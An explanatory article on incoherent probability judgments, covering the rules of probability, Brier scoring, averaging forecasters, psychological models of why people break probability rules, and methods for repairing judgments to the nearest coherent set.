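# Repairing incoherent probability judgments and weighting judges by their coherence

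## What are coherent probability judgments, and how is accuracy scored?

A probability judgment is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that a judge, either a person or an AI system, uses to express how likely they think something is. Decision-makers with little hard data often collect these judgments from several experts. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give the examples of stock analysts who help investors balance a portfolio and geopolitical forecasters who help governments decide where to spend money to guard against risk.

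Anyone who uses a forecast has to use it before the outcome is known. A ministry that asks in March whether a ceasefire will last until December cannot wait until December to find out which of its analysts to trust. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) starts from the same difficulty. If the ministry also has no record of its analysts' past accuracy, about the only check left is to ask each of them several related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. If an analyst gives a 70% probability to the ceasefire lasting and 50% to its collapsing, the ministry can tell in March that the analyst has made a mistake somewhere, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

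Forecasting researchers have built two methods on this check. One adjusts a judge's probabilities to the nearest set that fits together, and the other gives more weight to judges whose probabilities needed less adjustment. Both methods need an exact definition of "fit together" and a way to measure accuracy.

### The rules of probability

The standard rules come from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, identify three that are relevant to judgments. P(A) means the probability of A.

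Non-negativity means that no probability is below zero, or P(A) ≥ 0. This rule is hard to break on a response scale that starts at 0%, and the rule matters little in what follows.

Unitarity means that if several possibilities exclude one another and together cover every case, their probabilities sum to one: P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(Eₙ) = 1. Paleka and Sudhir give the example of a forecaster who gave the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Those two probabilities already sum to 120%, without counting any third party.

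Additivity requires that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true. Collins and colleagues illustrate it with the first man to set foot on the Moon. Suppose a judge, Ruth, gives 0.7 to "it was Neil Armstrong", 0.2 to "it was Buzz Aldrin" and 0.8 to "it was either Armstrong or Aldrin". The first two numbers add up to 0.9, so either the third should have been 0.9 or one of the others should have been lower.

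Other rules follow from these. A statement and its denial exclude each other and cover every case, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If E can happen only when F happens, then P(F) equals P(E) plus the probability that F happens without E. That added probability cannot be negative, so P(E) cannot be larger than P(F). For example, "rain and wind tomorrow" cannot be more likely than "rain tomorrow".

The formal definition of coherence avoids the need to check the rules one by one, which gets awkward as the number of questions grows. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution implies them all. The Moon questions have three basic possibilities: Armstrong, Aldrin, or someone else. A distribution splits a total of one among them, say 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Every other answer then follows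 by addition: 0.8 for "Armstrong or Aldrin", 0.3 for "not Armstrong". Ruth's numbers are incoherent because no split yields all three of them.

An older way to show what is wrong with incoherent probabilities is to treat them as betting prices. If the forecaster with the two 60% estimates is willing to trade at those odds, someone could sell that forecaster two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats win and the other paying a dollar if the Republicans win. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor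 could guarantee per unit staked. In one of their examples, a language model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a modest fall in a share's price, 0.3833 to a modest rise, and 0.8167 to the price landing in either range. The first two sum to 0.7833 instead of 0.8167, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

Whether a judge appears coherent also depends on which questions are asked. Any single probability between 0 and 1 fits some distribution, so testing coherence requires at least two logically related judgments. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding questions to a set can raise its measured incoherence or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A judge who appears coherent on two questions may therefore turn out to be incoherent when asked a third.

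### Coherence and correspondence

A judge's probabilities can be consistent with one another without matching what happens in the world. Psychologists call this match with the world "correspondence", which in this literature means accuracy.

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist of judgment, argued that research on human competence had divided into correspondence and coherence traditions, which he describes in a passage quoted in Dunwoody's (2009) *Introduction to the special issue*. Correspondence researchers look at how well judgments match the facts and rarely ask whether the thinking behind them was rational. They would be satisfied with a weather forecaster whose predictions come true, even if the reasoning was muddled. Coherence researchers compare judgments with a standard of logic or statistics, which they can do even when nobody could ever check the answer against the facts. Hammond thought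 the choice of criterion explained much of why psychologists disagreed about people, who often look irrational when measured against logic but well adapted to their surroundings when measured by how well they predict events. Work on repairing and weighting judgments combines the two criteria, using coherence to try to improve correspondence.

Coherent probability judgments can still be completely inaccurate. A judge who is certain that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon would give probability 0 to "Armstrong", 0 to "Armstrong or Aldrin" and 1 to "not Armstrong". These judgments satisfy every rule of probability, yet each is as wrong as a probability can be. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%.

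Fully accurate judgments must be coherent. Someone who knows the answer gives 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin, 1 to "Armstrong or Aldrin" and 0 to "not Armstrong". These numbers are coherent because they follow from a probability distribution that puts all its weight on the true possibility. The true chances for a fair die are coherent too, since they also follow from a single distribution. An incoherent set of judgments must therefore contain an error, although the incoherence does not show which number is wrong.

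The coherence check does give a minimum for the size of the error. Ruth's answers miss additivity by 0.1. The true values satisfy additivity exactly, so her three absolute errors must sum to at least 0.1. They actually sum to 0.7, as the next part shows, so the check doesn't detect most of her error.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to announce whatever would score well instead of what they believed. To remedy this, Brier coded each outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and squared the difference between that code and the forecast. Lower scores are better.

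Two versions of the Brier score are in use, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. Brier's original adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every category, including both rain and no rain, and runs from 0 to 2. Most later work on coherence uses only the event itself, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With two categories, the original score is exactly double the later one. For example, a 70% forecast of rain, followed by rain, scores 0.18 in the original form and 0.09 in the later one. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. In the one-event form, which the following sections use unless otherwise noted, those scores are 0.21 and about 0.095, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

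The main alternative is the mean absolute error (MAE), which Collins and colleagues use. It is the average distance between each probability and the true value across the questions. The table shows both scores for Ruth and for a second imaginary judge, Omar, whose answers are coherent (0.65 + 0 = 0.65).

| Statement | True value | Ruth | Absolute error | Squared error | Omar | Absolute error | Squared error |
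|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| Aldrin | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Armstrong or Aldrin | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| Mean | | | 0.233 | 0.057 | | 0.233 | 0.082 |

Ruth and Omar have the same MAE. Ruth has the better Brier score, even though her judgments are incoherent, because squaring gives large errors more weight and Omar's errors are concentrated in two answers. Collins and colleagues argue that no single scoring rule is correct, and that the choice should depend on how much worse a large error is than a small one for whoever acts on the judgments.

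There is one more difference, and it goes back to Brier's worry. A scoring rule is proper if a judge who wants the best expected score can do no better than to report the probability they really believe. Suppose the judge believes p and announces x. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − x)²; otherwise it is x². The expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

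The first term on the right does not depend on what the judge announces, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when x = p. Predd, Osherson and colleagues give the example of a judge who believes the probability is 0.6. If the judge honestly announces 0.6, the expected score is 0.24. Announcing 0.65 instead raises it to 0.2425, which is slightly worse.

Absolute error fails the same test. The honest judge expects an error of 0.48, the one who says 0.65 expects 0.47, and one who says 1 expects 0.40. On yes-or-no questions, then, judges can improve their expected MAE by rounding their opinions up to certainty, whereas the same exaggeration would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40. Even if nobody is trying to game the score, some people are overconfident by habit, and MAE will make them look more accurate than they are. The problem goes away when the true value is itself a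 probability that the scorer can calculate, as in a textbook statistics exercise, because a judge who knows that value gets a perfect MAE by reporting it.

### Combining several judges

With more than one judge, the simplest thing to do is to take the mean of their probabilities:

ȳ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n.

Statisticians call this equal-weight average an unweighted linear opinion pool. It is the most popular way of combining experts' judgments, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), and a scheme that weights judges unequally is worth using only if it outperforms this average.

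Averaging works best when the judges' errors point in different directions. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give the example of a quantity whose true value is 100. If two judges say 110 and 120, they are off by 15 on average, and their mean of 115 is also off by 15, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. If they say 110 and 80, they are still off by 15 on average, but their mean of 95 is off by only 5. Part of the error cancels because the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll named this situation bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006).

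The true value of a yes-or-no event is 0 or 1, an end of the probability scale, so two judges' forecasts can never fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose two judges give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. Their absolute errors are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3, and the error of their mean forecast, 0.7, is also 0.3. On such questions, the equal-weight average always has the same mean absolute error (MAE) as the average judge. If another combination of the same forecasts has a lower MAE, averaging alone cannot explain the improvement.

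Under the Brier score, by contrast, the two judges score 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13, while the averaged forecast scores 0.09. The gain, here 0.04, always equals the variance of the forecasts, so the more the judges disagree, the more the average improves on their mean score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the average is not guaranteed to beat every individual. Here, the judge who said 0.9 did far better than the average.

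The equal-weight average has two known weaknesses. The first, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* reports from earlier work, is that it tends to lie too close to 50%. If two doctors each put a diagnosis at 70% based on different tests, together they may have grounds for more than 70%, but their average is still 70%. The second is that averaging does not remove incoherence. If every judge is coherent and answers the same questions, the average is coherent too, but one incoherent judge can make it incoherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a panel in which one member, Chris, gives 0 to an event q and 0.6 to "p and q". The other two are coherent, with 0.20 and 0.10 for q and 0.10 each for "p and q". Averaging the three gives 0.10 for q and about 0.27 for "p and q", which is impossible because "p and q" cannot be more probable than q.

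### Who developed the methods

The psychologist Daniel Osherson contributed to most of the early work. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues started from the idea that people often know something about the chances of events but cannot express it in coherent numbers. They proposed finding the coherent distribution nearest to what a person had said. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi extended the idea from one judge to a panel. Joel Predd, Sanjeev Kulkarni and Vincent Poor, engineers at Princeton, worked with Osherson to make the computation fast enough for large panels. They later addressed panels whose members contradict themselves or skip questions, in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008).

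A second group, including Christopher Karvetski and David Mandel, extended the work toward intelligence analysis and practical forecasting. Their paper *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) further developed the weighting of judges. Mandel works at Canada's defense research agency, and Karvetski later joined the forecasting company Good Judgment. *Performance-Weighted Aggregation* (2023), by Collins, Mandel and David Budescu of Fordham University, surveys the wider family of methods that give some judges more weight than others.

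## Why do people give incoherent probabilities?

Ruth's answers about the Moon landing broke additivity in a common direction, with her probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin adding up to more than her probability for "Armstrong or Aldrin". Psychologists have found several regular patterns in errors like hers, but they disagree about the cause. Some think people rely on mental shortcuts, called heuristics, instead of the rules of probability. Others think people do follow the rules but apply them to faulty or scanty memories. The cause matters to anyone who combines forecasts, because averaging does not remove an error that every judge shares.

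### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In a 1983 study of the fallacy, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants ranked statements about Linda by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The second statement cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman first showed the two statements to separate groups, and the group that saw the longer statement ranked it higher than the other group ranked the shorter one. They then showed both statements to the same people, and in some versions more than 80% still ranked the longer one higher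 (Costello and Watts, 2012, *Surprisingly Rational*).

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the representativeness heuristic. People judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Other cases seem to come from the way memory works. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes a task in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", which cannot be right, since every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily than words with "n" in sixth place.

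Critics have suggested that participants misunderstood the Linda question. Some may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", or taken "probability" in a looser sense. Later researchers tested this by having people bet, which avoids the word "probability", or by asking how many of a group of women like Linda would fit each description. In the studies that Costello and Watts review, the fallacy rate fell to 10–50% when people bet and to 20–40% when they estimated how many women fit. So the fallacy is real, but less common than results from the Linda problem suggest.

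People also commit the fallacy where resemblance to a type cannot be the cause, for example when they bet on one-off future events or answer questions about imaginary aliens. It is most common when one of the two events is unlikely and the other likely. The disjunction fallacy, which is giving "A or B" a lower probability than B alone, is most common under the same conditions.

### Unpacking and support theory

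In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, one group put the chance that a death in the United States had a natural cause at 58% on average. Other people judged the natural causes separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites a larger one from two experiments on students that Mandel published in 2005. The students' forecasts of terrorism by al Qaeda and of terrorism by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times their forecasts of terrorism as a whole.

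Tversky and Koehler explained the effect with support theory. Its starting point is that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A judge who reads a description forms a sense of how strongly the evidence favors it, which the theory represents by a number called its support, s. To give a probability for A, the judge compares its support with that of the alternative, B:

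P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The probability of B rather than A has the same denominator, so the two always sum to one. The unpacking effect comes from one further assumption. Spelling out what a description covers tends to increase its support, because it reminds the judge of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more vivid. If A consists of two exclusive cases, A₁ and A₂, then

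s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Tversky and Koehler originally had an equals sign in place of the second inequality. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed it in 1997 to allow for judges who find more support for the cases when considering them one at a time than when seeing them listed together.

Suppose a detective has three suspects for a burglary, the butler, the cook and the gardener, and each has a support of 3 when the detective considers them individually. "Someone other than the butler" covers two suspects but doesn't name them, so its support is 4 instead of 6. The detective gives the butler a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43, and gives the cook and the gardener the same. The three probabilities sum to about 1.29, even though the probabilities of "the butler" and "someone other than the butler", 0.43 and 0.57, sum to one.

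Experiments don't always confirm that last prediction. Mandel and colleagues cite three studies in which people's probabilities for a statement and its denial summed to one, and four in which they summed to less than one. Those four include a 1999 paper by Laura Macchi, Osherson and David Krantz and a 2008 paper by Mandel. A judge who knows almost nothing about two rivers might give a 40% chance that the first is longer and a 40% chance that the second is. Support theory doesn't allow this, because its formula only compares the two sides, so weak evidence for both gives 50% and 50%, just as strong evidence does.

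Unpacking can also lower a probability. Zhu and colleagues contrast "lawyer" with "tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer", which cover the same people. People tend to give the longer description a higher probability when its examples are common, but they can give it a lower one when the examples are rare, which contradicts the first inequality above.

### Partitions and answers of 50%

The way a question divides up the possibilities also affects the answer. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich compared two questions about next week's weather: whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, and whether the hottest day will be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first brings to mind two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest or it isn't) and the second brings to mind seven. People gave Sunday a higher probability when they answered the first. Fox and Rottenstreich proposed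 that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the possibilities they have in mind, which gives 1/2 or 1/7 here, and then adjust too little for what they know. If so, a judge who answers both questions will tend to give incoherent probabilities without having changed their mind about the weather.

Some answers of 50% may not be estimates. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people who answer 50% often mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Whether this makes them incoherent depends on what else they judge. A judge who gives 50% to both "the butler did it" and "the butler did not do it" is coherent, even if both answers mean "no idea". But if the same judge also gives 50% to the cook and 50% to the gardener, the probabilities for the three suspects add up to 150%, which is incoherent if only one of them can be guilty.

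### Correct counting from a noisy memory

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that a single cause could explain several of these patterns. In their noise model, people estimate a probability by counting how often something happened among the episodes they remember. This method is sound, but people misread some of the episodes.

Suppose that a judge remembers 100 days, of which 20 were windy, and misreads each day with a probability of 0.1. On average the judge correctly counts 18 of the 20 windy days, and also counts 8 of the 80 calm days as windy. The estimate therefore averages 26% instead of 20%. In general, if P(A) is the share of remembered episodes that contain A and d is the chance of misreading an episode, the mean estimate is

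(1 − d)P(A) + d(1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d)P(A) + d.

Occurrences and non-occurrences are equally likely to be misread, but a rare event has more non-occurrences to misread, so its average estimate is too high. For the same reason, the average estimate for a common event is too low. With d = 0.1, a probability of 90% becomes an average estimate of 82%. Only a probability of 50% stays the same. Psychologists had long known that people avoid extreme probabilities, a tendency they call conservatism.

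The formula also shows when estimates will add up correctly. For a statement and its denial, the means sum to

[(1 − 2d)P(A) + d] + [(1 − 2d)(1 − P(A)) + d] = (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1.

If there are n exclusive cases that cover every possibility, their true probabilities sum to one, and each case contributes an extra d. The mean estimates then sum to

(1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

With d = 0.1, the total is 100% for two cases, 120% for four and 180% for ten. Support theory also predicts a total of 100% for two cases and more than 100% for more than two, but Costello and Watts object that unpacking alone doesn't explain the result for two cases, so Tversky and Koehler had to assume it separately. In the noise model, both results follow from the same formula.

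When a judge estimates n exclusive parts and also the whole that they make up, the parts exceed the whole by (n − 1)d on average. Ruth's excess of 0.1 on two parts is what the model would lead one to expect if d were 0.1. Mandel's terrorism forecasts are harder to account for. With two parts the mean excess is d, and the mean estimate for the whole is at least d, so the parts can average at most twice the whole. A ratio of 2.4 needs something more, such as extra noise for the more specific events. (If the 2.4 is an average of individual students' ratios, a few very low estimates for the whole could also have inflated it.)

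The conjunction fallacy comes from random variation around the means. Suppose the true figures in a judge's memory are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller". With d = 0.1, the estimates average 14% and 13.2%, close enough that chance will often reverse their order. In this simple version of the model, the fallacy rate cannot exceed 50%. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rates in the Linda problem to flaws in the problem itself. In later work they allowed for more noise in judging combinations than in judging single events. If d is 0.2 for "feminist bank teller" and still 0.1 for "bank teller", the mean estimates are 22.4% and 14%, and most people could then commit the fallacy.

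### Testing the noise model

For any two events, probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each of these four estimates may be biased, but if the noise is the same for all of them, then the mean of P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is

(1 − 2d)[P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)] + (d + d − d − d) = 0.

Costello and Watts tested this with questions about the weather in Ireland, such as the probability that a random day will be "cloudy and cold". In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and the disjunction fallacy in 51%, yet the expression above averaged only 0.66 on a scale of 100 points. A second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs, included further expressions. Under probability theory, all of them should equal zero, but under the noise model some should average d or 2d, because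 the noise terms don't all cancel.

| Combination | Mean expected under the noise model | Observed mean, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), first experiment | 0 | 0.66 |
| The same, second experiment | 0 | −3.90 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
| Four combinations with one d left over, such as P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 22.5 to 26.5 |
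| Two combinations with two d's left over | 2d | 48.7 and 52.7 |

The last two rows fit the model very well. The first group averages about 25 points and the second about 51, almost exactly double. The two middle rows fit less well. Costello and Watts pool them and report a mean of −0.01, but that mean is near zero because one row is about as far below zero as the other is above it. Each is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat all the answers as independent, which is a generous assumption. Zhu and colleagues note that extra noise in judgments of combinations can explain small departures like these.

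Costello and Watts argue that heuristics could not produce such a pattern, because the biases in four separate estimates would have to cancel by luck. This argument counts against heuristics unrelated to the rules of probability, but it doesn't show that people misread their memories. Anything that pulls all estimates toward 50% in the same proportion gives the same averages. For instance, if people gave the correct probability half the time and 50% the other half, their mean estimate would be 0.5P(A) + 0.25, which is the noise formula with d = 0.25, about the value in the table.

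### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues suggest another source for the pull toward 50%: people may be making a sensible correction for having little to go on. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a judge brings to mind a small number of cases, N, by remembering or imagining them. If the event happens in S of them, the obvious estimate is S/N. But someone who recalls a single throw at a coconut shy, and recalls hitting the coconut, should not conclude that they will hit it every time. The judge therefore combines the sample with a prior, a general expectation about what probabilities tend to be. With the symmetric prior that Zhu and colleagues use, this amounts to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample:

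estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β).

If β is 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. On average S equals N × P(A), so the mean estimate is

[N / (N + 2β)] P(A) + β / (N + 2β).

If we write d for β / (N + 2β), this becomes (1 − 2d)P(A) + d, which is the formula of the noise model. Everything that follows from that formula, including the sums for complements and for n cases, therefore also holds for the Bayesian sampler. In the Bayesian sampler, however, the judge reads every case correctly, and d depends on how few cases the judge considers and how strong the prior is.

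The correction makes a judge incoherent. Suppose the judge recalls one throw, in which the ball hit the coconut and knocked it off. With β = 1, the judge gives 2/3 to a hit, 2/3 to a hit that knocks the coconut off and 1/3 to a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Using the raw frequencies from that throw, the judge would have answered 1, 1 and 0, which is coherent but far too confident. Zhu and colleagues argue that the mind gives up some coherence for accuracy, and that it loses little by this because people who think of fresh examples for each question would hardly ever be coherent anyway.

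### Which account fits better?

The two models share a formula for the mean, so researchers first looked for differences in conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In Costello and Watts's noise model, a judge counts the remembered icy days and the frosty ones among them, with noise in both readings. In the Bayesian sampler, the judge thinks only of icy days and then makes the usual correction. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about two pairs of closely related descriptions, "icy" and "frosty" weather and "normal" and "typical" weather. For each pair, they examined four combinations of estimates that should average zero under the noise model. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the directions that the Bayesian sampler implies, and that model fitted 40 of the 59 people best. In another experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, these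 combinations did not distinguish the models, though the Bayesian sampler still fitted 52 people best.

This result counts against one assumption about conditional probabilities more than against noise in general. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a noise model that treated conditional probabilities differently would predict the same value as theirs for every average.

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, looked instead at how much people's answers vary when they face the same question three times. Let m be a person's mean answer to a question. The models imply different variances:

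noise model: m(1 − m) / N

Bayesian sampler: [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)] / N.

The two models differ in their predictions for an event that never happens. In the noise model, the judge sometimes misreads a case and counts the event as having happened, so the answers vary. In the Bayesian sampler, the judge never finds an instance and always makes the same correction, so the answer is always d. Across four experiments, three on the weather and one on future events such as an early British election, Sundh and colleagues found the subtracted term that the Bayesian sampler predicts. Their estimates of N ranged from about 3 to 7, so people seem to consider only a few cases. The evidence for the term is at the group level, since it was statistically clear in only 76 of the 323 individuals. The estimates of d, between 0.04 and 0.08, are also far below the 0.25 in Costello and Watts's data, so other causes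 may also contribute to bias. Simple heuristics fit the variation in answers less well than either model. They give a fixed answer, to which researchers usually add an error of constant size, but people's answers vary most near the middle of the scale.

*Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* (Powell, 2023) reanalyzed Zhu and colleagues' two experiments, which also supplied half of Sundh and colleagues' data, and reached a different conclusion. The Bayesian sampler cannot produce an answer below d or above 1 − d, because its correction always moves the estimate away from the ends of the scale. Powell found that 41% of the answers in the first experiment and 60% in the second fell outside the range implied by each person's own estimated d. Rounding can explain some of these answers, as when someone rounds 14% down to 10%, so Powell included rounding and random slips in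 the comparison. The best account combined noise in reading the samples, as Costello and Watts proposed, with Zhu and colleagues' treatment of conditional probabilities.

The question remains open, and both causes may well be involved. According to *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025), people distort probabilities when they make decisions because the brain represents them noisily and then interprets that representation using a prior.

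Several findings don't fit either model in its simple form. Both models imply that complements sum to one on average, so neither they nor support theory can explain the studies in which complements sum to less. The formula for the mean also doesn't include the number of possibilities a question brings to mind, so it gives Sunday the same probability under both of Fox and Rottenstreich's wordings. Nor does it explain why listing rare examples lowers an estimate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the examples determine where the judge's search of memory begins, and that a search that begins with rare cases finds fewer instances. *Noise in Cognition* similarly argues that the starting point of a sample still affects the result when the sample is small. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) later presented a model in which each thought influences the next.

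People also sometimes judge that, given A, C is more likely than B, yet judge "A and B" more likely than "A and C". Probability theory rules this out, because both combinations multiply the conditional probability by the same P(A). The Bayesian sampler also rules it out, because it moves every estimate toward 50% in the same proportion, which preserves their order. Costello and Watts's model can reproduce the reversal, but only with suitable settings for the noise.

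The rival accounts have their own problems. In one, people judge the probability of "A and B" by taking a weighted average of their probabilities for A and for B. An average always lies above the smaller of the two numbers, so the conjunction fallacy should be common for nearly every pair of events, but it is rare for some pairs. Another account uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of two measurements can affect the result, to explain why the order of questions affects people's answers. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) describes four experiments that tested the quantum account against the noise model. Zhu and colleagues report that the noise model matched people's estimates better, although their own simple model cannot produce order effects.

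### What the cause means for combining judges

In the noise model, a judge's error has a random part, which differs from one answer to the next, and a steady pull toward 50%. Averaging many judges' answers removes the random part but not the pull. If d is 0.1 for everyone, a thousand judges' average probabilities for four exhaustive cases will still add up to about 120%. On a yes-or-no question, the pull doesn't show up as incoherence. If an event's correct probability is 90%, judges will on average give it 82% and its denial 18%, which add up to 100% even though each is off by eight points.

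Averaging a person's repeated answers can make conjunction fallacies more frequent. Håkan Nilsson and colleagues had people judge the same statements twice, and each person's averaged answers contained more of these fallacies than their single answers did. Costello and Watts reproduced this in a simulation, where the rate rose from 16% to 19%, and attributed the increase to rounding. People who round to the nearest 10% often give "A" and "A and B" the same number, which is not a fallacy. Averaging breaks many of these ties, sometimes leaving "A and B" with the higher number.

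Weighting judges by their coherence can help only if judges differ, and Costello and Watts found that they do. They estimated d for each student in six ways, and the estimates agreed well (average correlation 0.79). Students with a higher d committed the conjunction fallacy more often (correlation 0.57). If misreading is the cause, these students' probabilities are also further from what their memories would support, so their incoherence is a reason to trust them less.

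If people are correcting for small samples, incoherence is a less reliable sign of inaccuracy. Suppose two judges each recall the same two cases and answer every question from them. One reports the raw frequencies and is coherent. The other applies the Bayesian sampler's correction with β = 1 and is often incoherent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coherent judge's expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the incoherent judge's is half that.

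## How can incoherent probabilities be repaired?

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that people can use probability theory to find inconsistencies in their opinions, but not to decide which opinion to give up. Researchers have mostly responded by making the smallest possible adjustment to all the answers involved in an inconsistency. Their methods differ in how they measure the size of the adjustment.

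### The nearest coherent answers

A hypothetical judge, Nadia, answers the Moon questions with 0.7 for Armstrong, 0.3 for Aldrin and 0.7 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". Her probabilities for the two men add up to 1.0, which is 0.3 more than her answer for "Armstrong or Aldrin". She could fix this by changing one answer, such as raising "Armstrong or Aldrin" to 1.0. The coherent approximation principle (CAP), which Osherson and Vardi proposed, instead replaces all three answers with the nearest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest total squared change.

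Suppose we lower the probability of Armstrong by x, lower that of Aldrin by y and raise that of "Armstrong or Aldrin" by z. The gap closes when x + y + z = 0.3, and x² + y² + z² is smallest when the three changes are equal. Each change is then 0.1, and the repaired answers are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. The squared changes add up to 0.03, compared with 0.09 if we closed the gap by changing only one answer.

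The incoherence score, ι (the Greek letter iota), is the distance between the original answers and the repaired ones:

ι = √[(0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.2)² + (0.7 − 0.8)²] = √0.03 ≈ 0.173.

Ruth's gap was only 0.1. Her answers move to about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.83, and her ι is about 0.058. Omar's answers were already coherent, so they stay the same and his ι is zero.

CAP does not use the facts, and it lowers Nadia's probability for Armstrong even though Armstrong is the right answer. Her Brier score still improves, from 0.09 to 0.08. This improvement is an instance of a general guarantee.

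Sharing the gap equally doesn't work if it would push a probability below zero. If Nadia had answered 0.7, 0.05 and 0.3, the gap would be 0.45, and subtracting an equal share of 0.15 would leave Aldrin's probability at −0.10. The nearest coherent answers are 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

### Why there is only one nearest set

We can treat Nadia's three answers as the coordinates of a point in space. Someone who knew the truth would answer (1, 0, 1) if it was Armstrong, (0, 1, 1) if it was Aldrin, and (0, 0, 0) if it was someone else. Every coherent set of answers is a weighted average of these three points, with the probabilities of the three cases as weights. The coherent answers therefore form a triangle with these points as corners, and CAP moves Nadia's answers to the nearest point of the triangle, which mathematicians call a projection.

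Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the general shape, a solid with flat faces and one corner for each way the truth could turn out. In their example, a judge gives probabilities for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". There are four possible kinds of day, so the coherent answers form a pyramid with four corners, and each of its four faces corresponds to a rule. Three of the rules are familiar: "warm and rainy" cannot have a negative probability, and it cannot be more probable than "warm" or than "rainy". The fourth is easier to overlook:

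P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1.

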